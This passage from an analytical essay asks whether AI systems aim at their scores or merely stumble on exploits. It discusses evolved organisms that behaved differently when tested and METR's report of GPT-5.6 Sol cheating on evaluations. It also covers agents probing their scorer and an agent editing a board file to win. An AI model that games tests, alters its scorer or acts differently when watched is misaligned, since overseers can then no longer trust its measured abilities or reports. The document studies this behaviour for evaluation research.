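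As with the REALab blocks, we can distinguish an exploit from an objective by changing the set-up so that the exploit stops working. Suppose the evolved tic-tac-toe player meets an opponent that stores a list of moves instead of a full board. A distant move now takes up almost no memory and wastes a turn. If the player only had a habit of making distant moves, it would keep making them. A player that aimed to crash its opponent, and had a model of how crashes happen, would look for another way. Thompson's circuit resembles the player with only a habit, because it fails at the wrong temperature and does nothing to restore the right one.

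An exploit that a system doesn't model may do as much damage as one it plans. Developers can reduce the risk from a narrow system by limiting its outputs and testing it on varied hardware. AlphaZero's network chooses from a fixed list of chess moves, which leaves much less room for a memory exploit than if it could output coordinates of unlimited size. Thompson's program would probably have found a less fragile circuit if it had tested each design on several chips at several temperatures.

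Selection can also interfere with tests of behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to remove mutants that copied themselves faster from a population of digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment that always supplied the same inputs. The organisms evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so faster mutants passed the test. They could do this without any concept of a test, simply by responding to particular inputs. A narrow player could pass an altered-record test for the same reason if its developers kept using the same few cases to select players.

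The distinction between an exploit and a model may blur. If the distant move worked only when the opponent was already low on memory, and slow replies were a sign of this, a network that received the reply times could score better by tracking them. Selection would favour that network, which would contain a crude representation of its opponent's memory. If it also looked ahead, it could choose moves because they would use up that memory, and the second premise would no longer hold.

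### Agents that can describe their scorer

The second premise already fails for agents built on language models, which have information about files and scoring programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' argument relied on people defining the search space in advance, but nobody lists all the plans such an agent can write, and one of them may be to change the test instead of doing the task.

METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, had to decide how to score cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it evaluated the model in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

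The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, so anyone who wants to know what the model can do has to decide what counts as doing the task. A chess network's rating would rarely depend on whether real or recorded wins were counted, because the two almost always agree. In August 2026, METR also reported that OpenAI agents involved in a security incident seemed mainly interested in how their evaluation's scorer worked.

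Neither finding shows that these agents have an objective about the score. An agent might cheat because it aims for a high recorded result, because it thinks the user wants the tests to pass, or because training rewarded similar shortcuts. The altered-record test could help distinguish these explanations, because these agents can understand a report that their scorer is faulty.

The answer can also differ between parts of one system. A language-model agent might play chess by using Leela to suggest moves. Leela's network would still represent only the game, but the agent would decide whether to play the suggested move or edit the file that stores the board. Evidence about the network's internal board would be of very little use in predicting what the whole system might do to win.
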